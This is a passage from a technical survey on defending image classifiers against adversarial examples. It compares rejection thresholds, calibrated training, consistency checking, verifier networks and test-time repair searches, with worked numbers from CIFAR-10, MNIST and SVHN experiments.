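A system that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer, so the accepted wrong answers alone cannot measure a defence. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a measure that also counts rejected clean inputs. Let f be the classifier together with its rejection rule. Its robust error with detection is

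Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ η ]

A rejected clean image counts as an error because ⊥ is not the true class y. A rejected attacked image does not.

For η = 0.010 and p = 0.90, the rule rejects 133 of the 1,000 clean images, and 22 images have an accepted wrong answer nearby. Wu and colleagues don't report how many images are in both groups, so the error could be anywhere from 13.3%, if all 22 are among the 133, to 15.5%, if none are. Even the lower figure is higher than the 11% error without rejection, so by this measure adding the threshold made the classifier worse.

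Over the whole test set, including the roughly 13% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack, the error rises from about 22% to between 24% and 26%. The comparison is less clear at larger radii. For example, at η = 0.020 and p = 0.90, the error on the 1,000 images is between 14.7% and 24.7%, compared with 21.7% without rejection.

The measure counts every rejection of an altered image as a success for the defender, even if the change is tiny and the model's label was right. An attacker who only causes needless rejections therefore doesn't raise this error, though some later definitions penalize rejecting very small changes.

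### When rejection is worth its cost

Robust error with detection gives a rejected clean image the same weight as a wrong answer. But when a person can examine the rejected input, a wrong answer is often much worse than the delay caused by rejection.

The results at η = 0.010 and p = 0.90 show how much worse it has to be. Suppose a share a of the inputs comes from an attacker, who submits an adversarial example where the attack finds one and the clean image otherwise. Per 100 inputs, the threshold prevents 8.8a wrong answers and causes at most 13.3 + 8.8a rejections. Rejection then certainly pays if

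8.8a > c × (13.3 + 8.8a)

If every input comes from the attacker, a mistake must be as bad as about 2.5 rejections. If one in ten inputs does, a mistake must be as bad as 16 rejections, and if one in a hundred does, about 150. For a defender who chose p = 0.90 because a mistake is as bad as ten rejections, attacks must make up about 17% of the inputs.

These figures understate the benefit of a threshold because they cover only 1,000 images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. A threshold should also catch some of the network's ordinary mistakes. But a stronger attack would get more wrong answers past it. The calculation still suggests that a high threshold makes more sense for a system that is likely to be attacked often, or one where a single mistake is very damaging, than for one that mostly receives ordinary photographs.

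### Signs of a failing threshold

If many attacked inputs have confidence just above the threshold p, an attacker may be adapting to the rejection rule, since one who knows p can stop as soon as the model's confidence in the wrong class exceeds it. Raising p would reject these inputs, but the attacker could adapt again if they can find mistakes that the model makes with confidence above the new threshold.

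Suppose a defender sets the confidence threshold p so that it rejects 10% of correctly classified clean images, but the deployed system rejects 25% of its inputs. The incoming images may differ from the held-out images used to set p, or an attacker may be lowering the confidence of correct answers. Lowering p to bring the rejection rate back down is risky before the cause is known, because it would also let more wrong answers through.

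A defender can also test whether the inputs a threshold rejects are classified less accurately than those it accepts. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of accepted answers if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than all the answers above it taken together. Accuracy before the band is removed is a weighted average of the band's accuracy and the accuracy above it, so removing the band helps only if the band is less accurate. Doku recommends checking this condition on held-out data before using a threshold. The paper's tests involve recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage, so the held-out data for a robust classifier would also need to include attacked images.

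The results of Wu and colleagues at η = 0.030 allow a rough version of this check. Suppose the system receives each of the 1,000 clean images once and each of the 347 adversarial examples once:

| Confidence | Clean images (right) | Adversarial examples (wrong) | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 135 | 137 | 50% |
| 0.99 or above | 765 | 160 | 83% |

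The middle band is less accurate than the lowest one, so confidence does not rank these inputs properly. The threshold of 0.90 still passes Doku's test because the answers it accepts are 75.2% accurate overall, but this is only one percentage point higher than the 74.2% accuracy without it. At η = 0.010, the same threshold raises accuracy from 90.1% to 97.5%. If confidence were a true probability, at least 90% of the accepted answers would be correct at either radius.

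Unusually good results can also be a sign of a weak evaluation. Tramèr proves that any detector can be turned into a classifier, though a very slow one, whose robust error at half the radius is no higher than the detector's. For 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, this classifier would have been far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, missed 19% of attacks and wrongly rejected 20% of clean images. These add up to a robust error of at most 44%, so the resulting classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half the radius, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

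Wu and colleagues' results pass this check. Their accuracy with detection over the whole test set is about 75% at η = 0.010, which implies a classifier with that accuracy at η = 0.005. The base model already classifies about 78% correctly at 0.010 under the same attack.

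## Training and checking models for better rejection

A confidence threshold on an ordinary adversarially trained network rejects few wrong answers near the trained radius, partly because the training loss is lowest when the network gives the right answer with high confidence at every point within that radius. Its confidence is therefore low only where it fails to learn this. A defender can instead train the network to give low confidence on altered images, or leave its confidence unchanged and test whether its answer stays the same under small further changes to the input.

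### Confidence that fades with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original. They argue that training a network to be correct and confident throughout a given radius does not teach it to be less confident just outside that radius, which would explain why attacks often succeed there. If confidence is already low at the edge of the radius, it may stay low farther out, so a confidence threshold can reject inputs there.

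Each training step uses a batch of images and attacks half of them.

1. For each image in the attacked half, PGD looks within the trained radius δ for the point x′ where some wrong class has the highest probability. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the point where the correct class has the lowest probability. With a threshold in place, a wrong answer at 0.4 does no harm and one at 0.95 does.
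2. The trainer measures how far the search moved the image and computes a weight λ = (1 − ‖x′ − x‖∞ / δ)^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. The target for x′ is a mixture. The true class gets λ, and all K classes, including the true one, share the remaining 1 − λ equally.
4. The trainer updates the network to bring its output at x′ closer to this mixture, and its output on the clean half closer to the true labels.

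With ten classes and a trained radius of 0.03, the targets are:

| Distance from the original | Weight λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.030 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fade is steep: the target is almost uniform at 0.01 already, the distance up to which Wu and colleagues wanted correct answers.

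A small example shows why this can help clean accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points exactly δ apart with different labels, and 70% of inputs are the first point. Adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points, so the best resulting classifier predicts the more common label everywhere and is wrong on 30% of inputs. In calibrated training, the target at distance δ is uniform, so neither point's label is used as a target at the other point. Stutz and colleagues prove that the best classifier then makes no errors.

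After training, the defender sets the threshold so that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. Stutz and colleagues then ran seven attacks with up to 50 random restarts and kept, for each image, the adversarial example with the highest confidence. Their error rate covers only images for which some allowed version passes the threshold, and gives the share of these for which an accepted version gets a wrong label. Rejecting a clean image doesn't count as an error. The CIFAR-10 results, with the same rejection rule for every network, were:

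| Error among accepted inputs | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, half clean images | Calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 18.3% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| ℓ∞ change up to 0.03 (as in training) | 59.9% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞ change up to 0.06 | 90.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length up to 2 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of absolute changes up to 24 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |

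Calibrated training makes fewer mistakes on clean images than adversarial training with a threshold, and it does much better against kinds of perturbation not used in training. But it does slightly worse against the attack it was designed for. Madry et al.'s larger network has an error of only 45.1% in the same test.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the best single attack run against the calibrated network found accepted wrong answers for 23.6% of images, while all 84 runs together found them for 39.1%. For adversarial training with half clean images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues correctly conclude that calibrated networks are harder to attack, but when separate runs keep finding new failures, a better attack will probably find more.

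Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built a stronger attack in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. The main attack of Stutz and colleagues targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest confidence. Chen and colleagues attack each wrong class separately, repeat this with three step sizes and count any success. They trained calibrated networks using the original recipe and compared the two attacks by robust accuracy with detection, which is one minus the robust error with detection. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this accuracy fell from 43.7% under the older attack to 27.7% under theirs. An adversarially trained network of the same design has 47.6% without rejecting any inputs. On SVHN at 16/255, twice the trained radius, the accuracy fell from 62.3% to 9.1%, so most of the apparent robustness to larger ℓ∞ changes was due to the older attack's weakness.

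*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness. The paper measures the accuracy of accepted answers with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correctly classified examples. When 100-step PGD was replaced with an attack that tries every wrong class, this accuracy fell from 51.68% to 34.21% for calibrated training, but only from 57.62% to 53.69% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Calibrated training likely had the larger drop because it makes the output nearly flat near the edge of the trained radius, so the gradient gives an attacker little direction even where confident errors exist nearby.

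The published CIFAR-10 error of 68.4% combined seven attacks, so it was less optimistic than the 43.7% accuracy suggests. Chen and colleagues also tested only ℓ∞ changes, so their results don't show whether the advantage holds for changes with a Euclidean length of 2. At the more usual length of about 0.5, Pang and colleagues found no advantage for calibrated training, whose accepted answers were 67.07% accurate, compared with 69.10% for adversarial training with a threshold.

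### Learning to predict mistakes

Knowing the probability a classifier assigns to the true class would help a defender more than knowing the probability it assigns to the predicted class. Pang and colleagues call the probability of the true class the true confidence. Their adversarially trained network classified 53.58% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. A threshold on ordinary confidence raised accuracy on the accepted images to 57.23%, and a threshold on true confidence raised it to 88.75%.

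Computing the true confidence requires the label, so the network learns to estimate it. A small extra network takes the same internal features as the classifier and outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is c · A(x), where c is the ordinary confidence, and training pushes this product towards the true confidence. The ideal correction is 1 when the classifier's answer is right and smaller when it is wrong.

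Used together, the two scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that A(x) is within e of its ideal value.

- If the answer is right, the ideal correction is 1, so the rectified confidence is at least c(1 − e).
- If the answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 1 − c. The rectified confidence is then at most (1 − c) + ce, which equals 1 − c(1 − e).

When an input's ordinary confidence c satisfies c(1 − e) > 1/2, its rectified confidence is above one half if the classifier's answer is right and below one half if it is wrong. With e = 0.05, this holds for all inputs with an ordinary confidence above 0.526.

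The weak point is the assumption about A(x), because the defender cannot check e without the true label, and an attacker can search for points where the correction is badly wrong. Pang and colleagues argue that learning A(x) to within 0.05 is about as hard as a classification problem with 20 classes, and estimate that 70–90% of unmodified test images may meet the condition. Meeting it at every point within the attack radius is much harder, and they compare this to training a classifier with certified robustness.

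In practice the gain was small. Under 100-step PGD at 8/255, the accuracy of accepted answers rose from 57.30% with ordinary confidence to 58.21% with rectified confidence. Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks that target the classifier and the rejection score together, and their method still did better than the methods they compared it with. But Chen and colleagues later measured a slightly higher robust error with detection for rectified confidence (51.2%) than for a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network (50.0%).

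Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, let the network learn the rejection region directly by adding an eleventh class, "abstain". On clean images, they use the ordinary loss for the true class. On attacked images, one version of the loss is

−log( F(x′)_true + F(x′)_abstain )

The loss is low when the network assigns a high probability to the true class, to "abstain", or to the two combined. A weight on the loss term for attacked inputs sets how much training emphasizes resisting attacks relative to clean accuracy.

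To succeed, an attack must give a wrong class a higher logit than both the true class and "abstain", so Laidlaw and Feizi maximise the largest wrong logit minus the larger of those two. They built six attacks, four based on PGD and two on DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest path across a decision boundary. A network trained against one of the PGD attacks tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi chose between two attacks at random during training.

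An adversarially trained network without the extra class correctly classified 77.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and attacks at 8/255 succeeded on 50.9%. With equal weight on the two parts of the loss, the abstaining network correctly classified 68.1% of clean images, abstained on 30.0% and misclassified 1.8%, while attacks succeeded on 35.8%. A second abstaining network, trained with four times the weight on attacks, reduced their success to 13.9% but abstained on 45.3% of clean images. This second network's robust error with detection is therefore between 46% and 59%, which may be no better than the 50.9% of the network that never abstains.

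*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) suggests that some such loss is unavoidable. It proves that, for two-class problems, an abstaining classifier can gain robustness only by performing worse on unaltered inputs, no matter how the rejection region is chosen. A better method can still give the defender more robustness for each clean image rejected. The abstain class did poorly by this measure in the comparison by Pang and colleagues, where its accepted answers were 51.67% accurate under 100-step PGD, against 57.30% for a plain threshold.

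### Checking whether the answer is stable

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a rule that requires no special training. The defender attacks the received image within a small radius s and rejects it if the attack changes the label. With an adversarially trained network, most clean images should lie far from any decision boundary, while most adversarial examples have only just crossed one.

The rule effectively reduces the distance an attacker can move an image. Suppose the attacker moves an image by η and the network accepts a wrong label for the result. If the check is perfect, every point within s of the altered image has the same wrong label. One of these points lies on the straight line back to the original, at a distance of η − s from it. The attacker therefore succeeds only on images that the base model already gets wrong within η − s. The drawback is that the rule also rejects every clean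 image within s of a decision boundary.

In the tests, a check radius of 4/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 50.9% to 29.2% and clean accuracy from 77.1% to 62.9%. A radius of 8/255 lowered them further, to 11.7% and 49.7%. At a similar clean accuracy, the best abstaining networks did only slightly better than the rule, but they did not need to run an attack on every input.

Chen and colleagues turned the rule into a practical defence with a much smaller radius. They call it consistent prediction-based rejection. For a received image x:

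1. The base model predicts a class.
2. PGD starts from x and takes 10 steps of 0.001, each lowering the probability of the predicted class, without moving any value by more than 0.0055.
3. The base model classifies the end point, T(x). If the class is the same, the defender returns it, and otherwise rejects x.

The radius of 0.0055 is about 1.4/255. Chen and colleagues chose it on held-out images so that the check rejects about 5% of the clean images that the model classifies correctly. The check rejects a larger share of misclassified images, so it rejects 9.6% of clean test images overall. Compared with a plain threshold, it adds ten forward and backward passes through the network, and one more forward pass to classify the end point.

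At an attack radius of 8/255, the argument about the attacker's reach gives η − s = 6.6/255. With a perfect check, robust error with detection could be no higher than the base model's ordinary robust error at 6.6/255. The base model in these experiments misclassifies about 15% of clean images and 52% of images attacked at 8/255, so linear interpolation puts that limit at roughly 46%. Chen and colleagues measured 43.3%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but the measured error may also be too low because the attacks missed some accepted wrong answers. The ten-step check is also imperfect, because PGD can fail to find a nearby boundary.

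To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker has to fool the model at both x′ and T(x′). Chen and colleagues therefore maximise, for each wrong class j,

log F(x′)ⱼ + log F(T(x′))ⱼ

The gradient of T(x′) is hard to compute because T(x′) is the result of a search. The first attack runs the search exactly but treats T(x′) as x′ when computing the gradient, which is reasonable because the two differ by at most 0.0055. The second attack ignores the check and makes the wrong class as probable as possible at x′. Both attacks used 200 steps, several starting points and three step sizes, and the evaluation also included AutoAttack.

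Robust accuracy with detection was 60.7% under AutoAttack alone, 57.4% under the attack on both points, and 56.7% under all the attacks together. The simpler attack on x′ alone lowered it to 57.5%, almost as low as the attack designed for the check. A short search apparently cannot overturn a confident mistake, so consistency checking also depends on a base model that rarely makes confident mistakes.

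Given that dependence, it isn't obvious why a stability check should catch errors that a confidence threshold misses. Kalita and Singh give a useful inequality. Let the margin be the gap between the two largest logits. For a change to the image to flip the label, the difference between the predicted class's logit and some other logit must fall by at least the margin. If Δ is the list of changes in all the logits, this requires

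margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length. The margin is already visible in the original output, so a stability check can add information only through the size of Δ. For mild changes such as blur or a small rotation on clean images, Kalita and Singh found that Δ added almost nothing. Among images with similar margins, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. The check by Chen and colleagues moves the image in a direction chosen to overturn the answer, and its advantage over a threshold suggests that the logits of attacked images give way more easily in that direction.

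### Making needless rejections cost something

Chen and colleagues object that robust error with detection doesn't count needless rejections of altered images, which can be disruptive. For example, if a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in.

They therefore give each rejection a penalty that depends on the size r of the change. The penalty is 1 for a clean image and never increases with r, because images with larger changes are harder to classify correctly, so rejecting them is more reasonable. One version stays at 1 for changes up to a chosen share α of the attack radius, then drops to 0. Another falls gradually, as (1 − r/η)^t. For each image, the attacker scores 1 if they can get a wrong answer accepted. Otherwise, they score the highest penalty of any rejection they can cause. The total robust loss is the average of these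 scores. The classifier has no access to r, so the penalties are used to compare methods and are not part of the rejection rule.

Different applications have different costs, so Chen and colleagues also define a robustness curve, which doesn't depend on any one choice. For each α between 0 and 1, it gives the share of images that meet two conditions:

- the classifier gives the right answer for every change up to αη, without rejecting any;
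- for every larger change up to η, it either gives the right answer or rejects.

At α = 0, the curve equals robust accuracy with detection. At α = 1, it equals ordinary robust accuracy, with every rejection counted as an error. If the penalty for rejection drops abruptly to 0 at α, the total robust loss is one minus the height of the curve at α. If the penalty falls gradually, the total robust loss is a weighted average of one minus the curve's height across values of α, with equal weights when t = 1.

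The curve revealed a serious problem with calibrated training. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues could make the network reject 99.3% of test images by changing each one by at most 0.02. The same network had excellent results on the older measures. It rejected 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% for changes up to 0.4, beyond the trained radius of 0.3.

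This is unsurprising given the training target. With a trained radius of 0.3 and ρ = 10, the target for the true class has already fallen to 0.55 at distance 0.02, which is probably below a threshold that nearly all clean digits pass. This steep drop teaches the network to reject altered images, but it also lets an attacker trigger a rejection by barely changing an image.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 images. They set each rejection rule to turn away about 5% of correctly classified clean images. In the table, lower losses are better:

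| Method | 8/255, only clean rejections cost | 8/255, rejections up to 1.2/255 cost | 8/255, cost falls steadily to 0 | 16/255, only clean rejections cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.892 |
| Adversarial training with a threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.895 |
| Calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.912 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.887 |
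| Adversarial training with consistency checking | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.829 |

When the only rejections penalized are those of clean images, a threshold lowers the loss by 0.024 and consistency checking lowers it by 0.091. Consistency checking still has the lower loss when rejections of slightly changed images are penalized too. For calibrated training, the loss then rises to 1.000, which means that each of the 1,000 images has either a tiny change that the network rejects or a larger one that it accepts and misclassifies. The loss is 1.000 even when rejections are penalized only for changes of up to 0.4/255. Such a change is smaller than one colour step in an ordinary image file, so an attacker would need another way to submit it. A limit of 1.2/255 allows changes of a whole step.

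Consistency checking loses its advantage when all rejections count as errors (α = 1). Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is then at most 44.4%, compared with 47.6% for the same base model without rejection. If a system treats a rejection as being as bad as a mistake, even for large perturbations, it is better to leave the check out.

The ranking also partly reflects who designed the attacks. Chen and colleagues used the same principles against every method, but they know their own defence best, and two of the three attacks meant to make it reject inputs rely on the approximate gradient. The third, which lowers the model's confidence, was the strongest on CIFAR-10. Their defence leads a plain threshold by 67 images out of 1,000. The lead also holds with TRADES as the base model, where the loss falls from 0.500 to 0.429.

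### A second network as verifier

All these methods either retrain the classifier or need one that is already robust. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps an ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its predictions. The classifier correctly labels 93.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images, more than most robust networks do.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, PGD alters each image within 8/255 to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, make the verifier stop predicting the true class, and make the classifier's internal activations resemble those of real images of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to recover the true label from the altered image while keeping its output close to the classifier's on clean images.

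In use, the defender rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier predicted. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set on clean images so that the rule rejects about 5% of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the rule rejected 5.55% of clean test images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system with attacks on both networks at once. They collected 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier and counted how many the verifier accepted:

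| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Share of successful attacks accepted |
|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255, as in training | 57.2% |
| APGD at 8/255, a variant with automatic step sizes | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack at 8/255, then PGD against both networks | 57.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, Euclidean length up to 3 | 95.6% |

A threshold on the classifier's own confidence accepted 99.4% of attacked inputs under direct attack, so the verifier is a large improvement for an ordinary network. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training against attacks on the verifier. In one run without that training, the accepted share rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The term that imitates internal activations improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made it a worse detector. Without that term, the verifier accepted 51.1% under PGD.

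An accepted share of 57% is still high, and it probably understates the danger because each attack aimed at one wrong class chosen in advance. A real attacker could try all nine and keep the best result. Consistency checking on an adversarially trained network had a total loss of 0.433 at the same radius, even though that figure counts rejected clean inputs and the attacks tried every wrong class. The measures differ, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't compare their system with a robust classifier, but a defender who can accept lower clean accuracy seems better off starting from one.

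The 95.6% comes from attacks with a Euclidean length of 3, which is six times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and longer than any change within 8/255 can be. The attacker could therefore make larger changes as well as a different kind of change. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the verifier accepted only 37.6% of attacks at the same length. Those images have many more colour values, so the same length means a smaller average change to each value, which may explain part of the difference.

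## Repairing an input by searching for a nearby confident one

A rejected image gets no class. To repair an attacked image instead, the defender assumes that a nearby image, such as the original, is classified correctly and with high confidence, and searches for it. Wu and colleagues call their version of this search Highly Confident Near Neighbor.

### What the search looks for

Given a received image x, the defender looks for the point z within ξ of x that maximises

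‖F(z)‖∞ − λ · |z − x|

The first term is the confidence at z, and the second is the distance from z to x, multiplied by a weight λ of zero or more. With λ = 10, a point that is 0.01 farther away must have 0.1 more confidence to be chosen. The model then classifies the chosen z instead of x.

The limit ξ and the penalty can use different measures of distance. An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest change to any single value. Once one value has moved by 0.01, moving the other 3,071 by the same amount does not increase an ℓ∞ penalty, whereas a Euclidean penalty grows with each value moved.

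Wu and colleagues define two variants. The most confident neighbour is the point within ξ with the highest confidence, found by setting λ = 0. The nearest confident neighbour is the closest point within ξ whose confidence is at least p.

Suppose an attacked image has two candidates nearby, a "deer" at distance 0.002 with confidence 0.91 and a "horse" at distance 0.010 with confidence 0.97.

| Objective | Deer | Horse | Class returned |
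|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident neighbour (λ = 0) | 0.91 | 0.97 | Horse |
| Confidence minus distance, λ = 10 | 0.89 | 0.87 | Deer |
| Nearest neighbour with confidence of at least 0.90 | distance 0.002 | distance 0.010 | Deer |
| Nearest neighbour with confidence of at least 0.95 | below 0.95 | distance 0.010 | Horse |

Choosing the most confident neighbour works better than penalising distance against an attacker who uses the whole attack radius, because the original image is then at distance η and any distance penalty disfavours the right class. A penalty is safer for clean images because it keeps the repaired image close to the input.

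The nearest confident neighbour method leaves an image unchanged if the classifier's confidence on it is already at least p, so it cannot correct a wrong answer with that much confidence. It works like a confidence threshold, except that it tries to repair images below the threshold instead of rejecting them. If no point within ξ of the image reaches p, the defender still has to reject the image or guess. The slow classifier in Tramèr's proof is similar. It keeps the detector's answer if there is one, otherwise searches for any accepted point within half the detector's radius, and picks a random class if it finds none.

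Wu and colleagues ran their repair experiments only with λ = 0, so they don't show whether a distance penalty helps.

### One targeted search per class

Confidence is awkward to maximise directly because the leading class can change as the search moves. But the highest confidence within ξ is also the highest probability that any single class reaches there. The defender can therefore run one search per class and compare the results:

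1. For each class l, start at x and use PGD to raise F(z)ₗ − λ|z − x| without moving any value by more than ξ.
2. Give the end point z⁽ˡ⁾ of each search the score F(z⁽ˡ⁾)ₗ − λ|z⁽ˡ⁾ − x|.
3. Keep the end point with the highest score and return the model's class for it.

With λ = 0, an attacker who wants the model to answer "deer" would run the same search with l set to deer. Wu and colleagues note that the defender could use any targeted attack for the search, including the Carlini–Wagner attack. In their experiments, they used PGD with 500 steps, starting from the received image without random noise.

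In practice, the defender should maximize the logarithm of the probability rather than the probability itself. The two gradients have the same signs, so the steps are the same when λ = 0, but the logarithm's gradient doesn't vanish numerically when the probability is tiny. The defender should also keep the best point along the path, since the last point may not be the best.

If every search finds its true maximum, the model's predicted class at the winning point is the class whose probability that search was maximizing. If another class were more probable there, that class's own search would have found a higher probability. Real searches can miss the maximum, so the two classes may differ, but only if the winning probability is below one half.

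The defender uses the same kind of search as an attacker but doesn't know the true class, so it has to try all ten classes and trust that the true one reaches the highest probability. An attacker, who knows the true class, needs to reach only one wrong class. The defender's trust is justified only if confident errors are rare near real images. On an ordinary network, Wu and colleagues could find a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.99 near almost every image, so several of the defender's searches would end with probabilities close to 1, and comparing them would do little to identify the true class.

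### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an image is a single number and that there are only two classes. The clean image is at 0 and belongs to class A. The attack radius and the search radius are both 0.010, and λ is 0. The probabilities change in straight lines between these points, and A stays at 0.97 to the left of 0:

| Position | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
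| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The attacker moves the image to 0.010, where B leads with confidence 0.55. The defender can search from 0 to 0.020. The search for A ends at 0 with confidence 0.97, and the search for B ends at 0.020 with confidence 0.80. The defender returns A, the correct class, because its confidence is higher.

A distance penalty would change this result only if λ were above 42. A's score of 0.97 − 0.010λ would then be lower than B's score of 0.55 for the unchanged image, so the penalty would prevent the repair.

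Now suppose that B reaches 0.98 instead of 0.80 at 0.020. The attacker does the same as before, and the search for A still finds 0.97. But the search for B now finds 0.98, so the defender returns B.

This is worse than a wrong answer without repair, because a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected the attacked image, which had confidence 0.55, but accepts the repaired image, which has 0.98. The defender's own search moved the image to a distance of 0.020, which is twice the attack radius and so beyond the attacker's reach. Using repair therefore requires checking for confident errors up to η + ξ from clean images, while rejection by threshold only requires them to be rare up to η.

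The defender could reject the image because the scores of 0.98 and 0.97 are nearly tied. This would combine repair with rejection, but it would also reject some images that repair would have classified correctly.

### Why one search cannot replace ten

A search that needs less computation might start from the attacked image and raise the confidence. In the first version of the example, the model predicts B at 0.010, so this search moves towards B, ends at 0.020 with a confidence of 0.80 and returns the wrong class. It misses the point at the other end, where the confidence is 0.97. Raising only the confidence in the class that the model already predicts fails for the same reason.

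Starting the search from several random points helps, but the searches may all fail. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows this for attacks with a one-dimensional example. The model has three classes, and only one of the two wrong classes can overtake the true class, at the left end of the allowed range. An attack that raises whichever wrong class is ahead goes to the right end and fails if it starts in the right half. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time. An attack that makes a separate attempt for each wrong class always succeeds.

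They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two random starts, the shared search succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that an attacker could change, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could win. The separate searches succeeded on all of these inputs.

Gowal and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear model. In such a model, the gap between two logits has no false peaks, so gradient steps lead to its maximum from any starting point. But the largest of several gaps can have a peak at each end, and the search may end at the lower one. In a deep network, even the gap between two logits can have false peaks, and they can construct cases where the shared search does better. They still found separate searches stronger on most of the image classifiers they attacked.

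An incomplete search also affects a defender differently from an attacker. Repair looks better than it should if PGD misses a nearby confident input for a wrong class, but it may fail on the image if PGD misses one for the right class.

### Entropy as a shortcut

Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the ten searches with a single search on entropy, which has a usable gradient without the defender choosing a class. The Shannon entropy is

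H(F(z)) = −Σ F(z)ₗ log F(z)ₗ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and about 2.30 when each of ten classes has 0.1. Since entropy falls as confidence rises, the search has to minimise it and add any distance penalty instead of subtracting it.

The Rényi entropy has an extra setting α, which can be any positive number except 1:

Hα(F(z)) = (α / (1 − α)) · log ‖F(z)‖α, where ‖F(z)‖α = (Σ F(z)ₗ^α)^(1/α)

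As α approaches 1, this becomes the Shannon entropy. As α grows without limit, it becomes minus the logarithm of the confidence, so minimising it is the same as maximising confidence. For the horse with probabilities of 0.78 for horse, 0.11 for deer and a little over 0.01 for each other class, the values are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0.92 |
| Rényi entropy, α = 2 | 0.48 |
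| Rényi entropy, α = 10 | 0.28 |
| Minus the logarithm of the confidence | 0.25 |

The Shannon entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, so it can rank two candidates differently than confidence does. A point with 0.60 for one class and 0.40 for another has an entropy of 0.67. A point with 0.65 for one class and the rest spread evenly over nine others has an entropy of 1.42. An entropy search selects the first point, although its confidence is lower and it has a strong rival class.

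The more serious problem is that entropy doesn't depend on which class is ahead. With two classes, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give the same entropy whichever class has the 0.55, and the quickest way to lower it is to raise the higher probability. In the one-dimensional example, small steps from 0.010 therefore lead to 0.020 and the wrong answer. The shortcut saves nine-tenths of the computation but tends to strengthen the attacker's label in the cases that need repair. Wu and colleagues report no results for either entropy version.

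The same difficulty arises when a method adapts a model's parameters. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. So low entropy does little to identify the right answer.

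In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid strengthening a wrong label by raising the prediction's entropy before lowering it. The first stage is meant to move a confidently misclassified image back to the decision boundary. Both stages also use a second task, such as giving the same answer after a rotation, to guide the changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, adding this to an earlier repair method raised its lowest accuracy across seven standard attacks from 51.0% to 58.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%.

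Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, also use a single search, which pushes against all the classes at once. Their method, Hedge Defense, maximises the sum of −log F(z)ₗ over every class l, which moves the output as far as possible from equal probabilities. They argue that adversarial training makes the loss for the true class flatter than the losses for the other classes, so the same steps raise the wrong classes' losses more.

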